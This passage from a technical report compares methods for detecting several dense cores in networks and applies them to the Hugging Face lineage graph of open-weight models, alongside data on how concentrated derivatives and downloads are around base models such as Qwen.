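Links between two peripheral nodes, or between different core-periphery pairs, add nothing to *Q*, so a division with many such links gets a low score. If every node is a core node, the formula becomes modularity, the usual score for dividing a network into communities.

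To find the best division, the algorithm starts with every node as the core of its own pair. It then visits the nodes in random order and considers moving each into a neighbour's pair, as a core or peripheral node. It makes the move that raises *Q* the most, and stops when no move raises it. Running it ten times reduces the risk of a poor result from a bad random order. The time for each round grows with the number of links, so the method is practical for large networks.

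Even a random network has some division with the highest *Q*, so Kojaku and Masuda add a test. They create 500 random networks with the same degrees, run the whole algorithm on each, and record the quality and size of every pair it finds. A pair in the real network counts as significant only if its quality is unusually high for its size. The threshold gets stricter as the number of pairs grows. With ten pairs and an overall error rate of 5%, each pair must be significant at about the 0.5% level. Nodes outside every significant pair are called residual and belong to no core or periphery.

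In the karate club, the method found two significant pairs, one around the president and one around the instructor, and ten residual members. In a worldwide network of airports, it found 23 significant pairs, most of them each centred on one region, while the earlier version, with Erdős–Rényi networks, had found ten. Munich was peripheral in the European pair even though it had more connections than some of the core airports.

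A network can have a high *Q* without having dense cores. The five unconnected hubs described earlier, each with ten thousand derivatives, have no core, but their *Q* is 0.85. Each family contains 20% of all the links, while the configuration model predicts only 3% in the positions that *Q* counts, so each family adds 0.17. The score is the same if the labels are swapped, so that each hub is the periphery and its ten thousand neighbours are the core.

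Kojaku and Masuda catch such cases with a separate check, which labels a pair bipartite-like instead of core-periphery if its core has fewer internal links than the configuration model predicts. Each hub in the example has no internal links, but the model predicts 1,000 link halves that join a hub to itself, so all five families fail the check. An analyst who reports *Q* without this check could mistake a collection of stars for a set of cores.

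Kojaku and Masuda acknowledge two other weaknesses in the method. Like modularity, it can overlook small groups in large networks. It also cannot recover a single core in a network with no other structure, as they found in their earlier paper when they tried the configuration model on artificial networks with one built-in core. This follows from the proof above, and it means that a result of "no significant pairs" does not rule out one big core.

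The number of cores may also depend on how one describes the network. Rombach and colleagues point out that the same network can be described as a single core divided into communities or as separate communities that each have a core, depending on the order in which its nodes are listed.

### Several cores and one general periphery

Yan and Luo (2016), in *Multicores-periphery structure in networks*, define a structure with several dense cores and a single periphery whose members belong to none of them. Kojaku and Masuda's scheme instead attaches each peripheral node to a particular core. Their scheme fits a quantised copy better, because the copy has one obvious parent.

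Their method begins with hierarchical clustering, which joins the most closely linked nodes first, then joins small clusters into larger ones until only one is left. At each stage, they treat the clusters as possible cores and all nodes still on their own as the periphery. They then calculate two densities:

core density = *C* / Σ [*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1)/2]

periphery density = *P* / [*m*(*m* − 1)/2 + *m* Σ *n*ᵢ]

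Here *n*ᵢ is the number of nodes in core *i*, and *m* is the number in the periphery. *C* is the total weight of links inside cores. *P* is the total weight of links that involve a peripheral node, including links to a core. Each denominator is the number of node pairs that could have had such a link. Links between cores count in neither density.

The score for each stage is the ratio *r* of core density to periphery density. Yan and Luo then reshuffle the links a million times without changing any node's total link weight, recalculate *r* for the same groups, and work out

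*z* = (*r* observed − mean *r* in the random networks) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of *r* in the random networks. The stage with the highest *z* gives the final cores. The method does not insist on several cores and can return one.

#### The karate club and the patent network

Yan and Luo weighted the karate club's links by the number of activities two members shared. They found nine cores and ten peripheral members. The instructor's core has five members, the president's has four, and six of the nine cores have two members each. Borgatti and Everett's method found one core in the same club, and Kojaku and Masuda's found two.

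Yan and Luo argue that finding one core and then splitting it cannot reproduce their result. Two members of the president's group are peripheral in the single-core division, so splitting that core would leave them out. Splitting the network into communities first does not work either, because it puts one of the two in a different community from the president.

The second network has 121 classes of patented technology, with links weighted by how many references the patents in two classes share. The method found 27 cores and left 29 classes in the periphery. The largest core has ten classes, including computing, information storage and electric communication. Other cores cover textiles, engines and metallurgy, and nine cores have only two classes each. The peripheral classes include tobacco, musical instruments and nuclear technology. The single-core method put baking, metallurgy and computing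 together, and a standard community method found only five groups, the largest with 41 classes.

The 27 cores are easy to interpret, which Yan and Luo offer as evidence for the method, but neither network has an independently known set of cores to check them against. The small cores are also less impressive than they sound, because any two nodes with a strong link between them already have the maximum possible density.

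#### What the score leaves out

*z* is good for choosing between stages but is a weak test of whether a network has cores at all. Yan and Luo choose groups to fit the real network, then measure the same groups in the random ones. Borgatti and Everett had warned against this kind of comparison, because groups chosen for their density in one network will nearly always look denser there than in a reshuffled copy. A fairer test would repeat the clustering on every random network and compare the highest *z* from each, much as Kojaku and Masuda do with *Q*.

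We can also learn little about the periphery from the score. Reshuffling doesn't change the total link weight of the peripheral nodes, so *P* equals that total minus the weight of the links among them. When peripheral nodes share fewer links, *P* rises and *r* falls, although a measure of sparseness in the periphery should rise. A high *z* must therefore come mainly from dense cores.

Kojaku and Masuda cite Yan and Luo's structure as an example of two cores sharing a periphery, but it fits that pattern only loosely. In a shared periphery, nodes have more links to both cores than expected by chance. Yan and Luo instead describe nodes with weak connections to everything. By the arithmetic above, no group can have fewer links than expected with every group, including itself, if the random networks preserve its nodes' degrees.

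Yan and Luo call both of their example networks small, and they leave unweighted, directed and very large networks to future work. Their patent network links 7,120 of its 7,260 possible pairs, so nearly all the information is in the weights, whereas the lineage graph has few links and usually no weights. Clustering time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of nodes, and the million reshuffles add to that. A network of 685,000 models has about 235 billion pairs, so using the definition at that size will require another way to find the cores.

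### Cores in layers

Another approach divides a network into nested layers that get denser toward the centre. A *k*-core is the largest set of nodes in which each has at least *k* links to others in the set. To find it, one removes every node with fewer than *k* links and repeats until every remaining node has at least *k*. Raising *k* one step at a time removes the layers from the outside in. This method is fast and works on very large networks. But Rombach and colleagues consider the *k*-core an extremely strict notion of a core, much like requiring everyone in a community to know everyone else.

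If every derivative has one parent, peeling removes the whole family tree at *k* = 2, however many derivatives its hubs have. The youngest models have only one link, so they go first, which eventually leaves their parents with only one link too. Only models in a closed loop or on a path between loops can survive, and a loop needs at least one model with two parents. In a lineage graph, *k*-cores therefore measure how merges connect families, and depend very little on how many derivatives a model has.

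Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles (2020), in *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks*, tested whether the choice between layers and Borgatti and Everett's two groups matters. They divided 142 networks both ways and measured the difference between the results with the variation of information, which is zero if two divisions are identical and grows with the information they do not share. The median difference was 2.9 bits per node, about 35% of the maximum. The two methods nearly always disagreed strongly on software networks, which may be the networks in the collection most like a lineage graph. The results were similar after the researchers allowed for the different number of groups in each method, so that number does not fully explain the disagreement.

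To decide which picture suits a given network, they wrote both as statistical models. In the hub-and-spoke model, *p*₁₁ is the probability of a link between two core nodes, *p*₁₂ between a core node and a peripheral one, and *p*₂₂ between two peripheral nodes, with

*p*₁₁ > *p*₁₂ > *p*₂₂

In the layered model, layer 1 is the innermost, and the probability of a link depends only on the outer of the two nodes' layers:

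*p*ᵣₛ = *p*₍max(*r*,*s*)₎, with *p*₁ > *p*₂ > *p*₃ and so on

In the layered model, a node in layer 3 is as likely to link to another node in layer 3 as to one at the centre. In the hub-and-spoke model, a peripheral node is more likely to link to the core than to another peripheral node. Gallagher and colleagues compare the models by description length, the number of bits needed to record the network using each model. The model that needs fewer bits fits better.

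Of the 95 networks small enough to test this way, some fitted one model better and some the other, often within the same field. In a network of retweets from the first hours of the #MeToo hashtag, the hub-and-spoke model fitted better, needing 7.6 bits per link against 9.9 for the best layered model. The researchers removed the most peripheral users and measured how many potential readers the hashtag lost. The layered model badly underestimated the periphery's share of those readers, with an error of 63% at one cut-off. An auditor who used the wrong model to estimate how much of a network's use lies outside the core could make the same mistake.

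Description length ranks the two models but does not show that either pattern goes beyond what the nodes' degrees alone would produce. Gallagher and colleagues also treat links as unweighted and undirected, and their models allow only one core.

### Links that run one way

All these methods ignore the direction of links in the versions that their inventors tested on real networks with the configuration model or a related model. Links in a lineage graph, however, run only from child to parent. Kojaku and Masuda warn that putting directed links straight into their formula could cause the same problems as doing so causes for modularity. Arthur uses "source-basin" for a one-way pattern from a sparse group to a dense one and "core-periphery" for links that run both ways, and shows that neither pattern can exceed chance in a network with only two groups.

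The simplest solution is to ignore direction when looking for cores, but to keep each model's number of parents and number of children separately when creating the random networks. If the reshuffling ignored direction too, it would turn quantised copies into parents, and the real periphery would look surprisingly sparse just because quantised copies hardly ever have children. A stricter version would also stop any model from descending from a younger one. Kojaku and Masuda note that one can replace the configuration model in their formula with a different random network, so the rest of the method could stay as it is.

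Core-periphery pairs are the best starting point for testing whether a network has several dense cores, because the method for finding them scales to large networks and its test refits the cores to every random network. The other definitions suit other questions better.

| Definition | Question to use it for | Compared with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single core (Borgatti and Everett) | Does a list of core nodes chosen in advance fit the ideal pattern? | Reshuffled labels | Mostly identifies hubs |
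| Continuous score (Rombach and colleagues) | In what order should nodes count as central? | No random network needed for the ranking | Gives no natural place to stop |
| Core-periphery pairs (Kojaku and Masuda) | Which nodes form cores, and which peripheral nodes belong to each? | Configuration model, with cores found afresh each time | Gives stars a high score unless the analyst checks for links inside the core |
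| Multicore-periphery structure (Yan and Luo) | Are there several dense groups, and which nodes belong to none? | Networks with the same link weights per node, but the same groups | Developed for small, weighted, undirected networks |
| *k*-cores | Which nodes remain when the loosely attached ones are gone? | Nothing, unless the analyst adds a test | Finds nothing beyond *k* = 1 in a tree |
| Layered and hub-and-spoke models (Gallagher and colleagues) | Is one core better described as an onion or as a centre with spokes? | Each other | Allows only one core |

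## What the tests show when applied to open-weight models

The lineage graph that Wei and colleagues built in February 2026 consists mostly of separate, roughly star-shaped families, and a star has no dense core. Merges add some loops, so small cores are possible. No one appears to have published a test for several cores on this graph, but the graph's published totals show that dense cores could hold only a small share of the models.

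### The graph in February 2026

The graph has 685,139 models and 682,785 links, so the average model has 1.99 links to parents or children. Wei and colleagues list 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges. These total 714,428, or 29,289 more than the number of models, probably because "base model" here means any model with children, so a fine-tune with children is counted twice. The excess almost exactly matches the 29,286 models that have both a parent and a child. If this is right, only about 32,100 models have no parent, and about 624,000, or 91%, have no children.

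Among models with five or more children, the number of children roughly follows a power law, with the chance of having exactly *x* children proportional to *x*^−1.92. The chance of having at least *x* children is then roughly proportional to *x*^−0.92, so models with at least 1,000 children are about an eighth as common as models with at least 100. This confirms that the graph has very large hubs, but it doesn't show whether those hubs link to one another.

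The graph splits into 29,362 components, which are separate groups of models. Within a component, any model can be reached from any other by following links in either direction. The largest component holds 43.7% of the models, and the others average 13 models each.

### How close the graph is to a forest

A tree is a connected network without loops, and a forest is a collection of trees. A tree with *n* nodes always has *n* − 1 links, so a forest has as many links as it has nodes, minus one for each tree. Any further links must create loops:

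links beyond a forest = links − nodes + pieces = 682,785 − 685,139 + 29,362 = 27,008

That is about 4% of all the links. Wei and colleagues do not report this number, but it follows from their totals, as do the last row and last column here:

| | Whole graph | Largest piece | All other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 685,139 | 299,490 | 385,649 |
| Links | 682,785 | 324,020 | 358,765 |
| Separate pieces | 29,362 | 1 | 29,361 |
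| Links beyond a forest | 27,008 | 24,531 | 2,477 |

The 4% matters because any dense core in a forest must be tiny, such as two linked models. A group of *n* nodes in a forest has at most *n* − 1 links among its *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so its density is at most 2/*n*. Ten models can have at most 20% of their possible links, and a thousand models at most 0.2%.

Only 2,477 links outside the largest piece are available to form loops. Even if each formed a loop in a different piece, at least 26,884 pieces, or 92% of the total, would still be trees.

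The surplus also limits the size of any cores. If every model in a group of *n* has at least *k* links to others in the group, the group has at least *kn*/2 links and uses more than (*k*/2 − 1)*n* of the surplus. With *k* = 10, all such groups together could contain at most about 6,750 models, or 1% of the graph. With *k* = 3, the limit is about 54,000 models, or 8%. The real numbers must be lower unless every surplus link is inside a core. There could still be many small cores. Ten models that all link to one another use only 36 surplus links, so the surplus is large enough for 750 such groups.

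Most Hugging Face models have no recorded parent, and Horwitz and colleagues warn that the true structure is "generally not a tree". The missing parents affect this result less than one might expect, because connecting a stray model to its one parent adds a node and a link, which creates no loop. Connecting two separate families through a missing parent creates no loop either. Undeclared merges are a bigger concern, since a second parent can create a loop. Some recorded loops are also false. For example, a quantised copy of a three-way merge that repeats the merge's parent list adds two surplus links, while a correct entry would add none.

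*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* keeps only one parent for each merge. This turns the graph into a forest, so no test on such data could find a dense core.

### Broad families with a few long chains

The families are usually broad and shallow. Among fine-tunes alone, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child links, 119.8 million pairs of siblings, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. The number of sibling pairs exaggerates the breadth because it grows with the square of family size, so a single model with 10,000 children accounts for 50 million pairs. The chains are more informative. If every model has one parent, each chain ends in a different model, which means about 21% of the fine-tunes came from another fine-tune. Only 10,965, or 6%, had fine-tunes as both parent and grandparent.

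Laufer and colleagues also calculated structural virality, the average number of links between two members of a family. It is just under 2 for a large star and about 14 for a single line of 40 models. Many families had low values, but some reached depths of nearly 40 generations, counting only the first-listed parent of each merge. Part of that depth may come from developers who repeatedly fine-tune their own work, which is why *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* treats a run of identical steps as one. Models at least two derivations from their origin still receive 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

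#### Do developers build on derivatives?

Wei and colleagues designed their Model Disruption Index to measure whether later developers build on a derivative or go back to its parent. For each model that has both a parent and a child, they count three kinds of new model released in the next 90 days:

- *X* derive from the model but not from its parent.
- *Y* derive from both.
- *Z* derive from its parent but not from the model.

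The index is

(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It runs from −1, if everyone goes back to the parent, to 1, if everyone builds on the derivative. With *X* = 3, *Y* = 1 and *Z* = 2, it is 0.17.

The average score over 29,286 models was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. Positive scores became more common only among models with more than about 149 children. Fine-tunes tended to score highest and adapters lowest. The median was −0.96 for models with under a billion parameters and −0.80 for those with over ten billion. The general pattern held for windows from 30 to 180 days.

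These scores are consistent with broad families in which most models are built directly on the same base. But they are a poor guide to which derivatives an auditor can ignore. A fine-tune that gains 100 children while its parent gains 1,000 scores −0.82, even though 100 models depend on it. A model whose first child appears after 90 days scores −1 if its parent had any other children in the meantime, however many descendants it gets later. An auditor choosing among derivatives would do better to count their descendants.

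### The result under each definition

A hub with *k* derivatives that have no other links forms a group of *k* + 1 models with *k* links, so its density is 2/(*k* + 1). With 1,000 derivatives, the density is about 0.002. A method that looks for dense groups should not call this group a core.

Kojaku and Masuda's quality score nevertheless rewards stars, as the example of five unconnected hubs showed. For any number *C* of equal stars, each star has 1/*C* of the links, the configuration model predicts 3/(4*C*²), and the total score is

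*Q* = 1 − 3/(4*C*)

Treating each star as a plain community, with no core or periphery, gives a score of 1 − 1/*C*. With 100 stars, that score is 0.99, while the core-periphery description scores 0.9925. The core-periphery description scores higher even though no star has a dense core, so a high *Q* for the lineage graph would mean very little without the check for links inside the core.

That check is hard for popular base models to pass. By Arthur's inequality, a core with 10,000 derivatives and no other outside links would need 38 internal links in a graph of this size. A single model has no internal links, and ten base models with 10,000 derivatives in total would need 38 of the 45 possible links among them. Developers rarely derive base models from one another that extensively.

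The check is much too easy for smaller families. A base model and its chat version pass with only the link between them if they have no more than about 1,650 derivatives in total. Running the method on the lineage graph could therefore produce many "cores" of two models. These might still fail the significance test, but even if they passed, they would be little evidence of dense cores in the ordinary sense.

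Borgatti and Everett's ideal single core fits open-weight models badly because it links every peripheral model to every core model, and most derivatives have only one parent. If the network consists of *C* large stars of equal size, with all the hubs labelled as core, its correlation with the ideal is about 1/√*C*, which is 0.45 for five stars and 0.10 for a hundred. Borgatti and Everett's looser version ignores links between core and periphery, but the stars have no other links to count.

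Yan and Luo's clustering would have trouble with ties. In an unweighted star, the hub is equally close to all its children, so the algorithm would first join it to an arbitrary one. This pair has a density of 1, and adding more children lowers the density. The method would probably report many tiny cores, each made up of a hub and one child no different from hundreds of others.

| Definition | Likely result for the lineage graph | Basis |
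|---|---|---|
| Single core (Borgatti and Everett) | Poor fit, because derivatives link to one hub rather than to all | Calculation for equal stars |
| Continuous score (Rombach and colleagues) | A ranking with hubs near the top, but no evidence of separate cores | What the method measures |
| Core-periphery pairs (Kojaku and Masuda) | Large stars fail, while some small families may pass through a single internal link | Calculation, with significance untested |
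| Multicore-periphery structure (Yan and Luo) | No large cores outside the merges, though possibly many trivial pairs | Density limit for forests |
| *k*-cores | Nothing beyond *k* = 1 in at least 92% of pieces, and at most 1% of models at *k* = 10 | Exact limits from published totals |
| Layered or hub-and-spoke model (Gallagher and colleagues) | Probably hub-and-spoke, since quantised copies link to hubs and not to each other | Judgement, with no fit published |

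### How merges could create cores

Any real cores are most likely to be among the merges. Laufer and colleagues describe merging as "marrying families", and suggested in 2025 that nearly all models might end up in a single connected piece as merges became more popular. By February 2026, the largest connected piece was still far from including nearly all models.

If only merges have more than one parent, the totals suggest that merges account for about 29,700 extra parent links, or about three parents per merge. Joining some 32,100 families into 29,362 connected pieces took only 2,735 of these links. Only the other 27,008 could form a core, because they run between models that were already connected, either within one family or between families that another merge had joined.

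Being in the same piece is weak evidence of a close relationship, because one link is enough to connect two families of any size. The largest piece includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, from which Wei and colleagues infer that much of the ecosystem evolves around a small set of "backbone models". But these three models have different architectures, so no one could have averaged their weights. At least some of the connections must come from composite models such as Eagle2.5-8B, which join working parts, or from mistakes in the metadata. Even in the largest piece, the average model has only 2.16 links.

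Merges within a family create denser patterns of links. If someone merges two fine-tunes of the same base, the base, the two fine-tunes and the merge have four of their six possible links. If people make ten different merges from the same three fine-tunes, those thirteen models have 30 of their 78 possible links (38%). This is far more than a tree allows, but the three fine-tunes don't link to one another, and neither do the ten merges. Kojaku and Masuda would call this pattern bipartite-like. To form a dense core in the usual sense, people would have to merge the merges with each other and with their ingredients.

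The result could change if one instead linked any two models that someone had merged together. The three ingredients would then form a triangle, and models that people often combined would form a dense group. Since averaging requires matching architectures, each popular architecture would probably have its own group. These groups would be the best candidates for several cores in the ecosystem, and the metadata needed to look for them is already public. The random networks used for comparison should keep the number of parents in each merge and the number of merges that use each model. Otherwise, a single merge with ten parents would look like a core.

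One could also look for a core made of whole families of models. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (Geremia, De Stefano and Fop, 2025) develops a method for finding a core made of whole communities and applies it to a network of 2,691 Italian academics. The method starts with a division into communities and calculates the density of links between each pair by dividing the number of links by the product of the two communities' sizes. It then sorts the communities into a core and a periphery. For open-weight models, each family, meaning a root model and its descendants, could be a community, with merges as the links between them.

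The density would need adjusting, however, because it can be very low for large families even when they share many links. Two families of 100,000 models with 1,000 links between them have a density of one in ten million, while two families of ten with a single link have a density of one in a hundred. Quantised copies would add to the size of the most important families and make them look isolated, so it would be better to remove models without children, other than merges, before measuring. The method also allows only one core, so it could identify one group of families that merge with one another but not several.

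*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with 1.86 million models and 3.02 million lineage links, but many of those links are probably duplicates. Hugging Face often publishes two tags for the same parent, one with the type of link and one without. Laufer and colleagues, whose data set has the same number of models, found only 320,065 parent-child pairs when they compared licences. If the 3.02 million links were all distinct and between those models, at least 1.16 million would be surplus, compared with 27,008 in the later graph, which would leave much more room for cores. Anyone who uses the 3.02 million figure should first remove the duplicates.

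### Denser networks around the models

Other records of the same ecosystem produce denser networks, and some do seem to have cores. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, linked developers who had committed changes to the same model repository on Hugging Face. Their data are from October 2023, when the site had 348,181 public models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Of about 100,000 developers, 89% had no collaborators. The researchers used *k*-cores to peel away the less connected members of the remaining 10,524:

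| Minimum number of links | Developers left | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,524 | 2,894 |
| 5 | 1,109 | 68 |
| 10 | 330 | 18 |
| 26 | 14 | 1 |

The last 14 developers all link to one another. Each has 13 collaborators but 26 links, because Osborne and colleagues counted each collaboration in both directions. They conclude that the community has a core-periphery structure.

The results also hint at several cores. Separate analyses by field ended with groups of 14 developers in multimodal models, 15 in language models and 6 in computer vision. Within each group, all or nearly all pairs of developers were linked. Some developers may belong to more than one group. The most connected developers overall had few links with one another, which is also evidence against a single elite.

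Still, the study links every pair of developers who commit to the same repository, which makes dense groups almost inevitable. One repository with 14 contributors can produce a perfect core of 14. The study did not compare the network with random ones. A fair comparison would shuffle who worked on what, while keeping the number of contributors to each repository and the number of repositories per developer the same.

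Osborne and colleagues built another network by linking models that appear in the same Space, a small web application hosted on Hugging Face. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, made 15 of the 100 models most often used alongside others, and Meta made 12. This network has the same problem, because a Space that lets visitors choose among fifty models links all fifty to one another.

Organisations also form a connected network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) maps interactions between companies and other actors recorded in public documents. It found communities that followed geopolitical and product lines, but 55.4% of the links ran between communities. The network's modularity was 0.416, meaning the share of links inside communities was about 42 percentage points higher than expected by chance. These results are evidence of communities with strong connections between them. The analysis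 looked for communities and the actors that bridge them, so it does not show whether each community has a core and a periphery.

Training data may matter more to an auditor than reused weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces the models and data sets behind releases such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron-3, including models used to write or judge training examples. Its graph has 2,526 nodes and 9,112 links. At least 72% of those links would have to be removed to leave a forest, in which at most one path joins any two nodes. Olmo 3 Instruct alone has 409 recorded ancestors, up to eight steps away. Lineage tags would miss most of these connections because they record only whose weights a developer reused. But the paper works backwards from a few well-documented models, so its graph leaves out the thousands of derivatives with no descendants that make the lineage graph so sparse,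 and the densities of the two graphs are not directly comparable.

Software is even less tree-like. The network of Python packages in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) has 123,992 nodes, one for each version of a package, and 685,660 links. At least 82% of the links would have to be removed to leave a forest, which is a network with no loops.

A core in one of these networks would not carry the same risks as a core in the lineage graph. A vulnerable package can affect models from unrelated families, and a biased data set can affect every model trained on it. Two developers who once worked on the same repository may have passed nothing on to each other's later models. An auditor should choose the network based on the flaw in question, and not use cores among developers to justify a list of base models to audit.

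### A test for several cores

The remaining uncertainty about the lineage graph concerns the merges, and a fairly simple test could resolve most of it:

1. Take a dated snapshot, keep every parent of every merge, remove duplicate links, and correct parent lists that uploaders copied from merges.
2. Repeatedly remove models with only one link until none remain. If very few models survive, any cores must be small, and the analyst can inspect them by hand.
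3. Run Kojaku and Masuda's method on the full graph, ignoring the direction of links, with ten random starts.
4. Repeat step 3 on 500 random networks in which every model has the same number of parents and children as before and no model is older than its parent.
5. Accept a core only if its core-periphery pair is significant, it has at least five models, and it has more internal links than both the configuration model and a tree of the same size would have.
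6. Run everything again without quantised copies, without composite models, and on a later snapshot. Keep the cores that reappear.

The minimum of five models in step 5 is a judgement, but some minimum is needed to exclude a base model paired with its chat version. The requirement for more links than a tree would have excludes a long series of official releases, each derived from the one before. The computation is manageable, with 5,010 runs (ten starts for each of 501 networks) and about 1.4 million link-halves to handle in each round of a run.

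If at least two cores remain after step 6, the graph has several dense cores. To test for Yan and Luo's structure, the analyst would pool all the models outside those cores and check whether they are sparsely linked to one another and to the cores. The results should also include the share of models and downloads attached to each core, since a core of hobbyists' merges may have few users.

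## Measuring how much descends from a few base models

A core-only audit can work without dense cores, provided that most of the models people use descend from a short list of base models. Two published figures suggest that they do, but don't make it certain. In one large sample, 161 base models account for 90% of the models, but that sample favours large families. The finding that 1.5% of repositories receive 99% of downloads concerns a rather different set of models.

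### What the 90% figure covers

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) to 161 base models, an average of about 610 models per base. They began with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, of which 2,008 named the models they ran. Those applications named 2,975 models in total. A program then followed each model's recorded fine-tuning links up to its ancestors and down to its descendants, which added another 106,236 models.

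Starting from applications makes sense for studying the models behind them, but it favours large families, because the program finds a family only if some application uses one of its members. Suppose every model has a 1% chance of being in an application. A family of 1,000 then has an over 99.99% chance of having at least one member in use, and the program collects all 1,000. A family of two has about a 2% chance. The sample will contain nearly every large family and hardly any small ones, so a few bases will dominate it even if there are tens of thousands of small families.

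Ma and colleagues also call any model that an application uses directly a base model, so some of the 161 may themselves be derivatives.

Wei and colleagues' lineage graph does include small families, and its totals limit the share of models that 161 bases could account for. The graph has 29,362 separate pieces, each with at least two models. A base and its descendants are always in the same piece, so 161 bases can account for models in at most 161 pieces. The other 29,201 pieces contain at least 58,402 models, or 8.5% of the graph. The 161 bases could therefore account for at most 91.5% of the models, and only if every piece they missed had just two models. The real share must be lower, but the totals are not enough to calculate by how much.

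The graph also omits every model without a usable parent link. In February 2026, only 750,495 of the 2,556,240 public models had one. If 90.1% of those descended from 161 bases, these descendants would make up about 26% of all models on the site. This figure is only illustrative, since it applies a percentage from one dataset to another. It would be about right if every unlinked model had been trained from scratch, but the share would be about 90% if the unlinked models had the same ancestry as the linked ones. Most of the gap between 26% and 90% thus comes from missing records, and an auditor could narrow it by looking for the parents of a random sample of unlinked models.

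### How many models derive from Qwen

In its August 2026 report on open models, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 of Google's models, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. Together these were about 8% of the 2.96 million public models at the time. By the end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

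Alibaba's own count for August, more than 300,000, is about twice Hugging Face's. Part of the difference is probably that Alibaba included derivatives on other sites, since CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, gives 151,448 as the number "on Hugging Face alone". Alibaba runs one such site, ModelScope, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. If a developer uploads the same derivative to both sites, a combined total could count it twice.

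The rest may come from a looser definition. In March, Hugging Face's count of models with a Qwen tag was nearly 1.8 times its count of Qwen derivatives. The same ratio in August would give about 270,000 models on Hugging Face alone. The looser count was already in use in January, when KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported more than 200,000 derivatives, citing Hugging Face. The tag count is a poor basis for an audit because a tag may mean only that a model uses Qwen's architecture.

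*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models. It leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The count excludes derivatives of image generators and of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Leaving out repackaged copies also makes a large difference. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 Qwen models converted to the GGUF file format, which would be nearly a fifth of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives if Hugging Face counted all of these conversions as derivatives.

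### Downloads favour small, old models

Downloads are more concentrated than descent. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. In March, Hugging Face put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. New uploads cannot explain such a large increase in five months, so the two figures must have been calculated differently.

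Even 1.5% of 2.96 million repositories is about 44,000, far too many to audit one by one. But Hugging Face reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models had 49.6% of all downloads. An auditor could therefore cover about half of all downloads with 200 audits, but would need tens of thousands to cover nearly all of them.

Many of those 200 models are unlikely to be on anyone's list of dangerous systems. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model for comparing sentences, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than twice the combined total for Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million) over roughly the same period, according to Fortune (2026). The entire Qwen family had 2.045 billion, according to TNW.

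None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and The AI Wire dates thirteen of them to 2022. Some of those thirteen are probably older, since Hugging Face's upload dates go back only to March 2022. Among repositories that list their model's size, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%. The pattern is weaker but still clear when Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models, with models under ten billion parameters accounting for about 75% of the downloads they track.

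An embedding model cannot write a phishing email or explain how to culture a pathogen, so an auditor concerned with that sort of harm should exclude these models when measuring how concentrated downloads are. They should be included if the concern is bias in search results, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 might then be the first model to test.

Downloads can be concentrated in a few models without being concentrated in a few companies. Hugging Face, using Longpre and colleagues' data, reports that independent and unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to about 37%. Many of the independents quantise, adapt or republish companies' models, so descent from base models may be as concentrated as before. But a list of only the companies' own repositories would have missed a large and growing share of downloads.

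### What downloads miss

Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download. If a company's test system fetches a small model again after every code change, 200 times a day, it will produce 73,000 downloads a year even if the model has no users. But a cloud provider might download a large model once, keep a copy on its own servers and offer it to millions of people, and Hugging Face would record a single download.

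Both examples are invented, but Lambert and Brand describe the same problems in real data. Automated pipelines, bots and repeated requests inflate download totals, especially for small models, while private copies and other download sites reduce them. Automation also affects upload counts. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026.

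Small models also lead partly because there are more of them. When Lambert and Brand compared only the ten most popular models in each size class, the typical model with one to nine billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the typical one with more than 100 billion. That gap is much smaller than the gap in total downloads.

Data from companies that run models for others come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, for example, passes customers' requests to models from many developers and counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model handles. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1% of the tokens OpenRouter recorded for leading open models, and Xiaomi's handled 27.2%. In Lambert and Brand's count of derivatives, Xiaomi is among the many smaller developers.

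These shares are also incomplete. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, which probably understates the share of developers such as Alibaba whose users are spread over many models. Its data also exclude models that companies run on their own servers. Still, open models clearly get a lot of hosted use. They handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 at Vercel, a platform for web applications, as the journalist 龙玥 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The six most popular models on OpenRouter at about that time all came from Chinese developers, including Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

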